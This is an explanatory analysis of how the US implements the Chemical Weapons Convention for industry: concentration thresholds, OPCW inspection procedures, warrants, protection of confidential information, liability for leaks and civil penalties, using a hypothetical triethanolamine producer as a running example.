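Section 402 of the Act bars the government from requiring reports or routine inspections for a substance that contains less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. The percentage is by volume or by weight, whichever is lower. Companies count only the scheduled chemical in a mixture, so 100 tons of a mixture that is 90 percent triethanolamine counts as 90 tons.

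The Act sets a minimum concentration cut-off, which BIS can raise but not lower. BIS originally chose 30 percent for Schedule 2. In 2009, the OPCW's member states agreed on stricter guidelines for the three Schedule 2A chemicals. These exempt mixtures containing 1 percent or less of the chemical. They also exempt mixtures containing between 1 and 10 percent, but only if the plant's yearly total of the chemical is below the inspection threshold.

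The United States responded more than thirteen years later, when BIS's 2023 rule lowered its cut-off for these three chemicals from 30 percent to 10 percent, the lowest the Act allows. A company whose plant makes 130 kilograms of PFIB in a 12 percent mixture now has to declare it, but if the mixture were 8 percent PFIB, none of it would count toward the declaration threshold.

The remaining gap is narrow. The OPCW guidelines would also exempt the 8 percent mixture, because 130 kilograms is well below the 1-ton inspection threshold. The two sets of rules differ only for plants that handle large amounts of these chemicals in weak mixtures, and the United States may have few or none. State already controls amiton and BZ as defense articles, and PFIB is a waste product from making fluoromonomers, whose producers already have to declare and admit inspectors as UDOC plants. BIS expected the 2023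 change to create few new filings, if any. The case is more interesting as an example of Congress writing a technical number into a statute. Closing the rest of the gap would take an act of Congress, while the OPCW's members can change their guidelines at a meeting.

For the other Schedule 2 chemicals, the American cut-off is still 30 percent.

UDOCs have their own exemptions. Section 403 of the Act exempts by-products that a company does not capture for use or sale and that end up in a waste stream. The regulations also exempt polymers, products of crude oil refining, food ingredients and anything made by a biological process such as fermentation. A site that makes only hydrocarbons or only explosives does not have to declare its UDOCs.

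These exemptions apply only to filings and inspections. A company with nothing to declare may still need an export license for the same mixture.

### From the company to The Hague

A filing goes first to BIS's Treaty Compliance Division. Companies can file on paper or through Web-DESI, an online tool. Officials there check that each declaration or report is complete and accurate, then compile the data into a report for the State Department.

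The companies' February deadline leaves only about a month before the national declaration. BIS warned in the *Supporting Statement* that if the United States failed to report, the OPCW's member states could suspend US rights under the treaty, and other countries could restrict chemical trade with American companies.

The Defense Department and other agencies send their own declarations to State, which combines them with Commerce's into the national declaration and forwards it to the OPCW.

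Checking forms for accuracy does not reveal companies that never filed one. BIS has been able to partly address this since 2006, when it gave itself authority to ask any company about its chemical activities to check whether it is complying. The company must answer by the date BIS sets. But this authority does not require companies to create or keep records, so a firm that has never filed might have little to show. Companies that file late or not at all can face civil penalties.

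The Bureau of Industry and Security requires companies that file to keep their supporting documents for five years from the due date or the submission date, whichever is later. The triethanolamine producer would have to keep its 2026 records until at least 28 February 2032, and longer if it filed late. Once its site is open to inspection, it must keep the records there or have electronic access to them, because inspectors will want to compare them with its declaration.

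## What happens when international inspectors visit an American plant?

BIS's Host Team accompanies OPCW inspectors whenever they visit a private American plant. If the owner refuses to let them in, BIS asks a judge for a warrant. At a Schedule 3 or UDOC site, the inspectors normally get 24 hours to tour the plant and compare its records with its declaration. American law also restricts inspections in ways that critics consider contrary to the Convention, and the president can refuse an inspection.

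### A routine inspection, hour by hour

Suppose the OPCW selects the triethanolamine site whose output grew to 250 tons. Because this is a Schedule 3 site, the Technical Secretariat must notify State at least 120 hours before the inspectors reach the plant. If the notice comes at 9 a.m. on a Wednesday, the inspectors can arrive no earlier than 9 a.m. the following Monday.

The State Department should send written notice and its authorization to the site's owner and operator within six hours, by 3 p.m. on Wednesday, or as soon as possible after that. The notice gives the type of inspection, the reason the OPCW selected the site, the start time and the inspectors' names. BIS then contacts the person the company named in its declaration and asks whether the company consents and whether it wants help preparing. If the company does not consent within four hours, BIS will seek a warrant. As of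 June 2026, *Notification, duration and frequency of inspections*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, still called for both agencies to send these notices by fax.

A BIS advance team usually arrives near the plant on Thursday or Friday, one or two days after the OPCW's notice. It arranges logistics and, if the company asks, helps it prepare for free. The Defense Department can help too, but the company normally pays for that. The State Department pays for small businesses and for most producers that handle only Schedule 3 chemicals or UDOCs. The idea of Defense help came from the U.S. Senate (1997), which recommended it in one of the 28 conditions it attached to ratification. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted the department reimbursed, according to a summary of the draft conditions in the U.S. Senate hearing record.

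On Monday, the inspectors and the Host Team show their credentials, and the company's staff brief them for up to three hours. The briefing covers safety rules, the site's layout, its manufacturing operations and any corrections to the declaration. Staff must mention every scheduled chemical on the site, including those the company did not have to declare. They can also point out where the company's trade secrets are.

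The inspection can then last up to 24 hours and takes place during ordinary working hours where possible. To check the declaration and rule out Schedule 1 production, the inspectors may look at reaction vessels, storage areas, laboratories, first aid rooms and waste-handling areas, interview staff, take photographs and ask for samples. They also read the records behind the declaration, starting from the beginning of the previous calendar year, and any records of the declared chemicals moving into, around or out of the site. If the site has been sold and the seller kept the old records, BIS can get them from the seller.

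Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors go through their written preliminary findings with the Host Team and the company. The OPCW later sends a final report, which BIS forwards to the company, giving it at least seven working days to comment. BIS also sends the company a letter listing anything it must correct, such as an error in its declaration. The company has 90 days after the inspection to report its costs from the visit to BIS.

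Schedule 2 sites get less warning, only 48 hours, so the advance team may arrive at about the same time as the inspectors. The visits are longer, and the inspectors also have to check that nobody has diverted the chemicals to a banned use. On their first visit, they collect information that the OPCW uses to decide how often to return, including the toxicity of the chemicals, the amounts in storage and how easily somebody could convert the plant to make weapons.

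The table gives the main limits for each class of site, from the Bureau of Industry and Security's inspection rules.

| Class | Minimum notice to State | Maximum length | Routine inspections per year | Facility agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before the team enters the country (72 for a first inspection) | Set in the facility agreement | Set by the OPCW according to risk | Always |
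| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before the team reaches the site | 96 hours | 2 per site | Yes, unless the company and the OPCW agree to do without |
| Schedule 3 and UDOC | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours | 2 per site, and 20 in the whole country | Only if the company asks |

The briefing and the meeting on preliminary findings do not count toward the maximum length.

### What the Host Team Leader decides

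The Host Team Leader, a BIS official at sites under the CWCR, has the most say over what the inspectors see. If they ask for access to a building, object or record, the leader decides whether the request is reasonable. After consulting the company, the leader also decides whether the inspectors may look at parts of the site beyond the declared plant and whether to agree to extend the inspection. At the end, the leader considers the company's views and gives the inspectors the US government's official comments on their preliminary findings.

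The leader has no discretion over some information. Unless the Convention requires it, an inspection may not extend to a company's financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data, or to its sales data other than shipment data. The inspectors also need the government's authorization to see technology covered by the State Department's arms export rules. The company must tell the Host Team if it knows it has such technology on site.

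The Host Team is supposed to help the inspectors verify the declaration and help the company deal with the inspectors, so its leader has two jobs that could conflict. The Bureau of Industry and Security similarly says it wants to demonstrate that the United States is complying while protecting business information as much as possible and keeping costs low. These aims are compatible when a plant is doing what it declared. They would be harder to reconcile if a company used confidentiality as an excuse to hide something, because the official judging the inspectors' request would come from an agency that had promised to protect the company.

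### Why the FBI attends and environmental regulators do not

Section 303 of the Act makes the State Department responsible for coordinating the choice of federal employees who accompany the inspectors. The department must make sure that an FBI special agent goes on every visit, keep out employees of the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, and keep the American group as small as possible.

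Congress did not explain these rules in the Act, so the reasons have to be inferred from its other provisions. One likely reason for the FBI's presence is that the bureau takes referrals of possible chemical weapons crimes. Another is that the inspectors themselves are a security concern. Section 309 requires the president to report to Congress every year on any "possible industrial espionage and misconduct of inspectors", and the FBI is the agency that investigates spying inside the United States. The second reason probably better explains why an agent attends every visit, since a routine inspection is unlikely to uncover a weapons crime.

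Section 303 also shows Congress's distrust of inspectors. The Convention lets a country reject individual inspectors. In deciding whether to do so, the president must give great weight to a reasonable belief that the person has links to terrorism, has committed what would be a felony under American law, or would pose a risk to American security or economic well-being. No court can review the president's decision.

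The ban on EPA and OSHA staff is most likely meant to keep a treaty inspection from turning into a pollution or safety inspection. The Act also normally bars inspectors from seeing records that a company keeps to comply with environmental and workplace safety rules, which supports this reading. Without such protection, a company with a minor waste problem would have a reason to refuse consent even if it had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

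The protection is incomplete, though, because Section 404 requires the government to share information from inspections with other federal agencies to enforce "this Act or any other law". An EPA official cannot accompany the inspectors around the plant, but could still receive evidence of an environmental violation that the Host Team came across.

### Consent and warrants

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from unreasonable searches and seizures. Some opponents of the Convention claimed that its inspections would violate the Constitution. The Senate addressed this claim with two of its conditions. Condition 12 states that nothing in the Convention requires or authorizes the United States to do anything that its Constitution prohibits. Condition 28 required the president to certify, before ratification, that the government would obtain a warrant whenever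 an owner refused an inspection.

President Clinton accepted all 28 conditions the day after the Senate's vote (Clinton 1997, *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Congress then wrote the warrant requirement into section 305 of the Act. The government must first ask for consent, which the owner can withhold "for any reason or no reason". Federal agencies cannot make a company give up this right in order to win a government contract. Critics of the Act thought this could hinder routine inspections, according to a 2003 Congressional Research Service report.

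For a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of wrongdoing. It applies to a federal judge, who hears only the government's side unless the government asks otherwise. The government's affidavit must cover the following points:

- the Convention is in force for the United States;
- the site has to file under the Act and is subject to routine inspection;
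- the inspection has the purpose that the Act allows for that class of chemical;
- which areas, documents and items the inspectors want to search or seize;
- the site has had no more than one routine inspection that year and, for a Schedule 3 or UDOC site, the visit will not take the national total above 20;
- the OPCW selected the site according to the Convention's procedures;
- when the inspection will start and end, and that it will stay within the Convention's time limits unless the owner agrees to more.

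If the affidavit shows all this, the judge must promptly issue the warrant. The warrant sets out the same details and, if known, names the inspectors and the American officials going with them.

The search is reasonable largely because of the rules for selecting sites. The OPCW has to choose Schedule 3 and UDOC sites at random, for instance with specially designed software. It weights the choice to spread inspections fairly across countries and to reflect what it knows about each site. A judge can therefore check that the government is not using the treaty to single out a company it dislikes. For Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites, which the OPCW selects by risk, the affidavit has to show that the OPCW considered the chemicals, the site and the work done there.

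Even if State takes its full six hours to notify the owner and the owner then takes four hours to refuse, BIS still has 110 hours to get a warrant before inspectors can reach a Schedule 3 or UDOC site, but only 38 hours before they can reach a Schedule 2 site.

A company gains little by refusing consent, because BIS's rules require a company that consents to provide the same degree of access as under a section 305 warrant. The main benefits of refusing are a written list of what the inspectors may search and a veto over extra time. The State Department's *Regulations for Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1999), in the Code of Federal Regulations, allow a civil penalty of up to $48,119 a day for willfully blocking an authorized inspection. Since the Act expressly allows owners to withhold consent, the penalty presumably applies only after a judge has issued a warrant.

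Congress expected companies to challenge the arrangement in court. Until the end of 2000, district courts had to put constitutional challenges by anyone subject to a search under the Act ahead of almost all other civil cases, and the full court of appeals had to hear any appeal promptly.

### Challenge inspections

For a challenge inspection, the OPCW gives the State Department only 12 hours' notice before the team enters the country. The inspection can last 84 hours. The State Department decides when to notify the plant's owner and must give the owner any appropriate evidence or reasons from the country that requested the inspection.

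If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant. To get one, it must show probable cause (enough evidence to reasonably believe that somebody has violated the Act) and describe exactly what it wants to search and seize. The Senate set this standard in condition 28, and section 305 repeats it.

A foreign government's suspicion might rest on intelligence that it does not want to share with an American court, or might be too weak to justify a warrant. If the owner refused entry, the US government could not obtain a warrant, and the inspectors might never get inside, even if the president wanted to admit them. The owner of an ordinary declared plant has much less power to stop a routine inspection, because the government can get a warrant for one without any evidence of a violation.

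### Facility agreements and the cap of 20

A facility agreement settles in advance how the OPCW will inspect a particular site. It lists which areas, equipment, computers, records, data and samples are open to inspection and which are not, and it covers notice and timing. This is useful for a plant with sensitive processes, because the company doesn't have to negotiate access to each room during the inspection.

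The agreement is between the US government and the OPCW, so the company is not a party to it. The inspectors and the Host Team negotiate a draft during an inspection, usually the first. The company can help BIS prepare, observe the talks as far as the Convention allows, and comment before the agreement becomes final. BIS takes part in the final negotiations and must approve the result, and the State Department makes sure the United States and the OPCW conclude the agreement. The agreement cannot take away the owner's right to refuse consent to a later inspection.

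New Schedule 1 facilities need an agreement before they produce more than 100 grams a year. Schedule 2 sites normally get one, but Schedule 3 and UDOC sites get one only if the company requests it. A company that expects one short visit in many years may reasonably decide that an agreement isn't worth negotiating.

The United States can receive at most 20 inspections a year across its Schedule 3 and UDOC sites, while Schedule 2 sites have no national cap. BIS attributes the cap to the Convention, and the Act reinforces it by making it a condition for a warrant. The OPCW carried out 147 inspections of Schedule 3 and UDOC sites worldwide in 2024, so the United States could have received at most about one in seven of them. The cap limits the burden on American industry, but once the country has reached 20 inspections, declaring more plants does not bring more.

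### How the disputed restrictions became law

Critics of the Act objected to the president's power to refuse inspections, the ban on sending samples abroad, and an exemption that narrowed companies' duties to file reports and admit inspectors. Of these, only the sample ban can be traced to the Senate's 28 conditions.

The Senate Judiciary Committee added the other two restrictions when it replaced the whole text of S. 610, the administration's bill, with its own version. The Senate passed that version on 23 May 1997, a month after voting for ratification. The U.S. Senate record for that day shows that it already had a "national security exception" in section 307 and the exemptions in sections 402 and 403. The Convention's advocates supported the bill anyway and intended to get these parts revised before it became law, the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported. But in October 1998,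 the House put the language of S. 610 into the spending package without amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's later report.

The defenders have left less on record than the critics. Both Congressional Research Service reports say the refusal power and the sampling ban are meant to protect national security and companies' proprietary information. Ten days before the Senate passed the bill, Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who had voted against ratification, said Congress had to "take care of the rights of US citizens", according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. This is a good argument for the warrant rules, but it doesn't explain the president's power to refuse, because a president could use that power even when the owner had consented or a judge had issued a warrant.

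### The president's power to refuse an inspection

Under section 307, the president may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The decision must be "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", but the Act does not require the president to give evidence or consult anyone. Most of the debate was about challenge inspections, but the wording also covers routine ones.

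While Congress was still considering the bill, the arms control analyst Amy Smithson argued in Issues in Science and Technology that section 307 directly contradicted the Convention, which requires members to accept challenge inspections at any time and at any place on their territory. The Congressional Research Service agreed in 2003 that the Convention has no provision allowing a country to deny an inspection, and reported critics' view that a refusal could put the United States in violation.

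Defenders of section 307 can point to a real risk that a hostile member state, which like any member can request a challenge inspection, might use one to look at a military site or defence contractor that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. But Smithson replied that the Convention already had ample protections for secrets, and that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted them. If so, section 307 protected against a danger that the agencies most affected thought they could manage.

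The critics have the stronger legal argument, at least for challenge inspections. However, section 307 would break the Convention only if a president used it. The critics also feared that other governments would copy the American exception, as Disarmament Diplomacy reported when the bill became law in 1998. It also reported that the Act strictly limited how many American facilities could face challenge inspections, but the Act has no such limit. The report may have confused challenge inspections with the routine ones that the cap of 20 covers.

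If other governments copied the exception, the United States would lose some of its ability to investigate suspected cheating. In 2003, it accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of activities inconsistent with the Convention, but had not asked the OPCW for formal action against Iran or Sudan. American officials said a challenge inspection would be ineffective at finding hidden weapons and might wrongly clear a guilty country. If they were right, weakening challenge inspections would do the United States little harm. But if a future administration wanted one, the other government could cite section 307 as a reason to refuse.

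### Samples that cannot leave the country

Condition 18 of the Senate's resolution required the president to certify, before ratification, that no sample taken in the United States under the Convention would go to a laboratory abroad for analysis. Clinton sent Congress his certifications under the resolution on 25 April 1997 (Clinton 1997, *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Section 304 of the Act later banned sending these samples abroad for analysis, and the State Department's regulations repeat the ban.

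Inspectors can still take samples. They make a request, preferably in writing, and the Host Team Leader passes it to the company. The company can volunteer a sample or explain why it should not have to provide one. If it does not volunteer, it normally has to provide one anyway. But if Commerce, after consulting the Host Team Leader, thinks the request may fail one of the tests in State's regulations, State must decide with the interagency group whether to require the sample. The tests include whether taking the sample would be unsafe, needlessly disrupt the plant, conflict with a facility agreement or threaten national security. State can therefore block a sample on security grounds without the president having to refuse the inspection.

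When the government requires a sample, the company chooses who takes it. In a routine inspection, the analysis may check only for undeclared scheduled chemicals unless the inspectors and the American side agree otherwise after consulting the company. This limit reduces the risk that inspectors will learn the recipe for a product.

During a challenge inspection, the Host Team can negotiate further limits on where and how the inspectors take samples, and on whether samples leave the site. The inspectors may also sample air, soil or waste in a band up to 50 metres wide around the site, but only with consent or a warrant.

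Supporters of the ban could argue that a company loses control of a sample sent to a foreign laboratory, where somebody might analyse it for commercial secrets. Smithson acknowledged that inspectors would rarely need off-site analysis, because they bring their own equipment. She was concerned about the few cases in which a detailed test by an OPCW-certified laboratory could settle whether a country had cheated. Other countries would trust a result less if every test had to take place in the country under suspicion.

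The ban probably makes little practical difference in a routine inspection, because inspectors rarely take samples for analysis. It would matter most in a challenge inspection with an ambiguous on-site result, when the United States would have the strongest interest in convincing others that it had nothing to hide.

### Narrower duties for companies

In 2003, the Congressional Research Service reported that section 403's exemption for waste by-products was meant to ease the burden on industry, particularly paper manufacturers. Critics thought its wording was too broad and would prevent inspectors from using an effective and fairly unintrusive sampling method.

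The method was probably testing waste, since a plant's wastewater can contain traces of what it has made. The concern seems overstated, because the exemption in section 403 of the Act applies only to unscheduled chemicals and so does not cover a search for nerve agents or their listed precursors. BIS's rules also let inspectors visit waste-handling areas. A company might still cite section 403 to resist a particular test, but its argument would be weak.

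Section 402's limits on weak mixtures keep BIS from fully adopting the OPCW's 2009 guidelines, but Congress cannot have intended this, since the OPCW issued the guidelines more than a decade after the Act.

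## How is companies' confidential information protected?

The Act protects a company's secrets fairly well from competitors and the public, but much less well from other parts of the US government. Inspectors normally may not look at some kinds of data. Commerce can refuse to release much of the rest, and an official who leaks it can go to prison for up to five years. If an OPCW inspector leaks a trade secret, the company can sue the United States, which then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. No company appears to have brought such a case.

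### What counts as confidential

Section 103(g) of the Act, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, defines confidential business information as trade secrets, or commercial or financial information that is privileged and confidential. The information must come from an American person or company, through the US government, or from an inspection on American territory. The definition expressly includes:

- any chemical structure;
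- any plant design process, technology or operating method;
- anything about a plant's operations that identifies the type or quantity of chemicals it uses, processes or produces;
- any commercial sale, shipment or use of a chemical;
- the financial, research and other data that section 304(e) keeps out of inspections.

BIS has gone through its declaration forms field by field and marked only some fields as confidential. According to BIS's *Confidential Business Information*, part 718 of the CWCR, most of the Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 forms and two of the Schedule 3 forms contain confidential business information. The UDOC form contains none. A UDOC producer that disagrees must identify the information it considers confidential in a cover letter and give its reasons.

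BIS does not explain why UDOC declarations get no automatic protection under the Act, but the likely reason is that the form asks for so little. UDOC producers file most declarations, so most declarations lack this protection. BIS's policy is not to release anything from declarations, reports or notifications to the public, according to the *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*. But a policy is easier to change than a statute, and the Act's criminal penalty for leaks covers only confidential business information.

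### What inspectors may not see

Unless the Convention requires access, section 304(e) bars inspectors from seeing financial, research and other office records, as well as data on the people and vehicles entering and leaving the site.

The list protects business records better than manufacturing methods. A chemical company's most valuable secret is often how it makes something, but the list does not cover process designs or operating methods. It could hardly do so, because inspectors have to look at the equipment to rule out weapons production.

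Inside the plant, the company must tell the Host Team what is secret. It can then cover or remove anything the Host Team decides the inspectors do not need. The Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows inspectors to request only what they need for their task and bars them from recording unrelated information they come across. Sensitive photographs and plans can stay locked up at the site. Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that checking compliance would unavoidably put some trade secrets at risk, but concluded that companies could reduce the risk by preparing in advance.

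### Who may receive the information

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Section 404 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act exempts confidential business information from such requests, but requires the government to disclose it in five situations.

| Recipient | When the government must disclose | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW and other member states | When the Convention provides for it | Recipients must protect it according to its classification |
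| Committees of Congress | When the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction asks in writing | Members and staff may not pass it on unless the law allows it |
| Other federal agencies | To enforce the Act "or any other law" | None on which laws |
| Participants in a legal proceeding | When it is relevant | Kept confidential as far as practicable |
| The public | When the government decides that disclosure is in the national interest | Normally 30 days' notice and a hearing if the company objects |

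The OPCW has three classification levels for confidential information: restricted, protected and highly protected. The United States marks all the facility information in its declarations as "protected", and marks secrets that inspectors learn on site as either "protected" or "highly protected". But the Convention entitles member states to see each other's annual declarations, so a declaration can reach foreign governments, some of which own chemical companies, without anyone leaking it. This is a good reason for letting Schedule 3 and UDOC producers declare a range instead of an exact figure.

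Before a national-interest disclosure, the State Department must notify the company that submitted the information and any other company the information concerns. If a company objects, the agency that wants to disclose must review the objections and hold a hearing. State must announce the outcome at least 10 days before the planned disclosure. The company cannot veto the disclosure, and section 404 does not define the national interest. State can skip the notice if giving notice would harm national security or law enforcement, and then the company may not find out in time to object.

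### Prison for leaks

A current or former federal official who willfully discloses confidential business information, knowing that this is prohibited, faces a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. The official may also have to forfeit property. Section 404 applies the same rules to the OPCW's staff.

The crime covers information whose disclosure subsection (a) prohibits, and subsection (a) mentions only disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. A defendant could therefore argue that the crime doesn't cover secretly selling a file to a competitor. A court would probably reject this argument, because Congress also applied the section to OPCW employees, who don't answer requests under that Act.

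Prosecuting an OPCW inspector would also be difficult, because inspectors have legal immunity, which the Director-General may waive in serious cases. The Annex's ban on staff disclosing secrets has no time limit, but the secrecy agreements they sign expire five years after they leave, and a manufacturing process can stay valuable for much longer.

### How much does "any other law" weaken the promise?

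Under Section 404, the government has to hand over a company's filing if the EPA, the tax authorities or workplace safety officials need it to enforce their own rules. The section covers enforcement of "any other law", not just laws on serious crimes or national security.

The exception for legal proceedings is also broad. It covers any proceeding, under the Act or any other law, in which the information is relevant. Read literally, it might even help a rival that is suing the company over a patent, although the heading, "Information for enforcement actions", suggests that Congress had government cases in mind. BIS's rules mention only proceedings under the Act, so a company that relied on them would underestimate the risk of disclosure. The rules add some protection in Commerce's penalty cases, where hearings are closed unless the judge finds good cause to open them.

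The exception probably matters little for an ordinary declaration, because an environmental regulator can learn almost nothing from a production range about whether a plant is polluting. The exception matters more for inspections, when the Host Team might notice a violation.

The exception therefore does the most harm to companies that are breaking some other law, and few people would want to protect them. It does much less harm to a law-abiding company that only wants to keep its process from competitors. But it also gives lawbreaking companies a reason not to file at all, which is a problem for the government because BIS has only limited means of finding them. A compute registry would have the same problem if other agencies could use its filings.

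### Why the United States pays for an inspector's leak

Sending a leaker to prison does not compensate the company, and the OPCW will not compensate it either, because under its Annex the OPCW is not liable when its staff breach confidentiality. Section 103 makes the US government liable instead. Australia's chemical weapons law, by contrast, included a section headed "Australia not liable for acts or omissions of Organization etc." (Australian Government, 1994).

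An American company can sue the United States for a "taking" or for a tort. A taking is the government's seizure of private property without just compensation. The Court of Federal Claims hears these claims, though district courts can also hear those of up to $10,000. A tort is a civil wrong, such as the theft of a trade secret, and federal district courts hear these claims. Both kinds of suit cover the acts of American officials as well as OPCW inspectors. The United States cannot defend itself against either by pleading sovereign immunity, the principle that a government cannot be sued without its consent.

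The taking claim is slower, because the company must give the State Department a year's notice, but it is easier to prove. The company must first make a basic case that an OPCW official or inspector disclosed or took its proprietary information without authorization, and the burden then shifts to the United States to disprove the claim. In judging the basic case, the court considers how valuable and significant the information was, whether it was already available, how far it rested on patents or trade secrets, and whether the technology emerged elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection.

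The last factor is especially useful to companies, which will rarely have direct evidence of a leak. However, the rule on burden of proof mentions only OPCW personnel. If a Commerce employee leaked the secret, the company could still sue, but the burden of proof might not shift.

Companies do bring taking claims over trade secrets in other fields. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Does Government Disclosure of a Company's Trade Secrets Amount to an Unlawful Taking...?* (2024), described one by Vanda Pharmaceuticals in the same court. Vanda claimed that the government had disclosed secrets about its drugs to competitors seeking approval for generic versions.

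### A leaked process design

Suppose the triethanolamine producer has an unusual reactor layout that greatly reduces its energy costs. An OPCW inspector sees it during a visit in 2027, later leaves the organisation, and sells the details to a foreign manufacturer. In June 2029, the manufacturer opens a plant with the same layout.

The layout is confidential business information because it is part of a plant design process. The company could not hide it from inspectors who needed to see the reactor. But if the company told the Host Team that the layout was secret, the United States would mark the information "protected" or "highly protected", and the company would have a record that it treated the design as a secret.

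The company notifies State in July 2029 that it intends to claim a taking. State then has to seek redress by diplomatic and other means. If State alleges a breach to the OPCW, the Director-General must promptly investigate, and can punish the culprit if the breach is proved. A dispute between the United States and the OPCW would go to the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission. The year after the company's notice does not count toward its deadline for suing.

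If the State Department's efforts fail, the company can file its claim in July 2030. The company shows that the inspector saw the reactor, that the layout was valuable and not public, and that a copy appeared abroad two years later. If the court accepts this as a basic case, the United States has to show that the inspector was not the source, perhaps by proving that the manufacturer developed the layout itself. That could be very hard, since most of the evidence would be abroad.

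Suppose the United States loses and has to pay $40 million. Section 103 makes it government policy to recover the full amount, and the Act requires sanctions of at least ten years on the inspector. It requires the same sanctions on the manufacturer if it knowingly encouraged the leak. They include:

- a ban on buying American arms and controlled technology;
- a ban on loans from American banks;
- blocked assets;
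- no landing rights for their aircraft.

The financial measures would matter most to an inspector, who is unlikely to be buying missiles. If the leak was willful, the Act also bars the inspector and any spouse and minor children from entering the United States. The same ban applies to the manufacturer's corporate officers and controlling shareholders.

If a foreign government knowingly helped, the president must notify Congress within 30 days of receiving persuasive information of this and must sanction that country for at least five years. These sanctions end American arms sales and most foreign aid to the country. The president can waive them on national security grounds, but can't waive the sanctions on the inspector and the manufacturer. Full repayment can suspend any of the sanctions. If the inspector acted for their own government and that government refuses to reimburse the United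 States, the Attorney General can sue it in Washington.

The company can also sue the manufacturer in an American court without waiting for the United States to lose. This might be the better option if the manufacturer has assets in the country. But the sanctions on the inspector depend on a finding that the United States is liable. The sanctions would not have applied if State had obtained compensation in 2029 and the company had dropped its claim.

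### Has a company ever lost a secret?

There appear to be no public reports of a lawsuit under section 103, or of trade secrets lost through an OPCW inspection in the United States. This is only moderate evidence that no secrets have been lost, because a company might settle quietly or never connect a competitor's new product with an inspection several years earlier.

Section 309 of the Act requires the president's annual report to Congress on inspections to name every party claiming a loss of trade secrets, and to describe how each loss happened and what the government did about it. BIS's 2025 *Supporting Statement* confirms that inspection data still goes to Congress under section 309. It mentions no losses, but it is mainly about paperwork and had no particular reason to mention them. The annual reports do not seem to be public.

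The international record is similar. OPCW (2016) reported that nobody had asked the Confidentiality Commission to resolve a dispute in the nineteen years since its creation in 1997. In 2024 its 20 members were still practising on mock cases, and the OPCW's deputy head told them they were ready to act "if called upon" (Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*). This record covers inspections in every member state, so it is better evidence than the American silence alone. But a company cannot itself take a case to the Commission, and its government might prefer to settle privately.

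## What happens to a company that files late or not at all?

A company that forgets to file faces no penalty, because the Act punishes only willful failures. If it knowingly refuses, it can owe up to $9,624 for each missing filing, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to a year. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) investigates, drafts the charges, negotiates and represents the government, but the Secretary of State opens the case and makes the final decision on the penalty order. BIS's public list shows only one completed case, a $35,000 settlement in 2011.

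### Only willful failures count

Section 405 of the Act makes it unlawful "willfully to fail or refuse" to keep required records or submit required filings. Section 306 also uses "willfully" in its ban on refusing entry to inspectors or disrupting their work. Both sections appear in *Title I General Provisions* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

Commerce's enforcement rules, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 719*, do not define "willfully". In civil statutes, American courts generally take the word to cover both deliberate breach and reckless disregard of a legal duty. The only known penalty case ended in a settlement, so how a judge would apply the word to a late declaration is partly guesswork.

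If the employee who handles the triethanolamine producer's filings leaves in January 2027 and nobody takes over, the company might miss the 28 February deadline, notice in April and file then. It would owe nothing, because it did not file late willfully. The same excuse would be less convincing if it missed the 2028 deadline too, because a company that knows it has missed one deadline and does nothing to avoid missing the next is arguably reckless.

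The company's position is worse if BIS writes to it in March and again in April, and the plant manager reads both letters but does not file until July. BIS can then prove that the company knew it owed a declaration and waited months to file. A judge would probably call that willful, unless the company could show, for instance, that it honestly believed its output was below the threshold. Filing in July would not erase the violation, though it might reduce the penalty.

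If the company instead replies that it objects to the treaty and will never file, its failure is willful on any reading of the word.

The standard also protects companies that have never heard of the Convention, which are the ones BIS has the most trouble finding. A company loses this excuse once BIS contacts it, so even a reminder that the company ignores is useful to BIS as evidence of willfulness. BIS can also use its 2006 authority to demand information by a set date. A company that knowingly ignored such a demand would probably commit a separate violation, since section 405 covers "any report, notice, or other information".

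Section 405 punishes a company for refusing access to a record "that is exempt from disclosure", so on a literal reading a company could refuse to show officials its ordinary records. This is probably a drafting error, since Congress is unlikely to have meant to give officials access only to secret records, but a company's lawyer could try to use it. Commerce's rule closes the gap by covering every required record, while State's rule, in the eCFR's *Subpart C—Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements*, repeats the Act's wording.

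### How much a company can owe

Section 501 of the Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, sets maximum civil penalties of $5,000 for each filing or record violation and $25,000 for each day of obstructing an inspection. The State Department raised both amounts for inflation every year from 2016 to 2025. The January 2025 figures were still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR.

| Violation | Maximum in the Act | Current maximum | How it adds up |
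|---|---|---|---|
| Not filing, not keeping records or refusing access to them | $5,000 | $9,624 | Per violation |
| Refusing or obstructing an authorized inspection | $25,000 | $48,119 | Per violation, with each day counting separately |

Commerce's rules still listed the original penalty amounts in April 2026, so a company that read only those rules would think the penalties it risked were about half what they are.

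The maximum penalty for willfully filing late is $9,624, whether the company files one day late or one year late, so the penalty gives it little reason to hurry once the deadline has passed. The total rises only with the number of separate failures. If the triethanolamine producer filed neither its September nor its February declaration and kept no records for either, BIS could probably charge it with four violations, for a maximum of $38,496.

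Obstructing an inspection costs more. Inspectors can spend up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site. An owner that kept them out for four days despite a warrant could owe up to $192,476, which is still a small sum for a large chemical manufacturer. It could owe more if the government treated the violation as continuing after the inspectors left.

### From a letter to a final order

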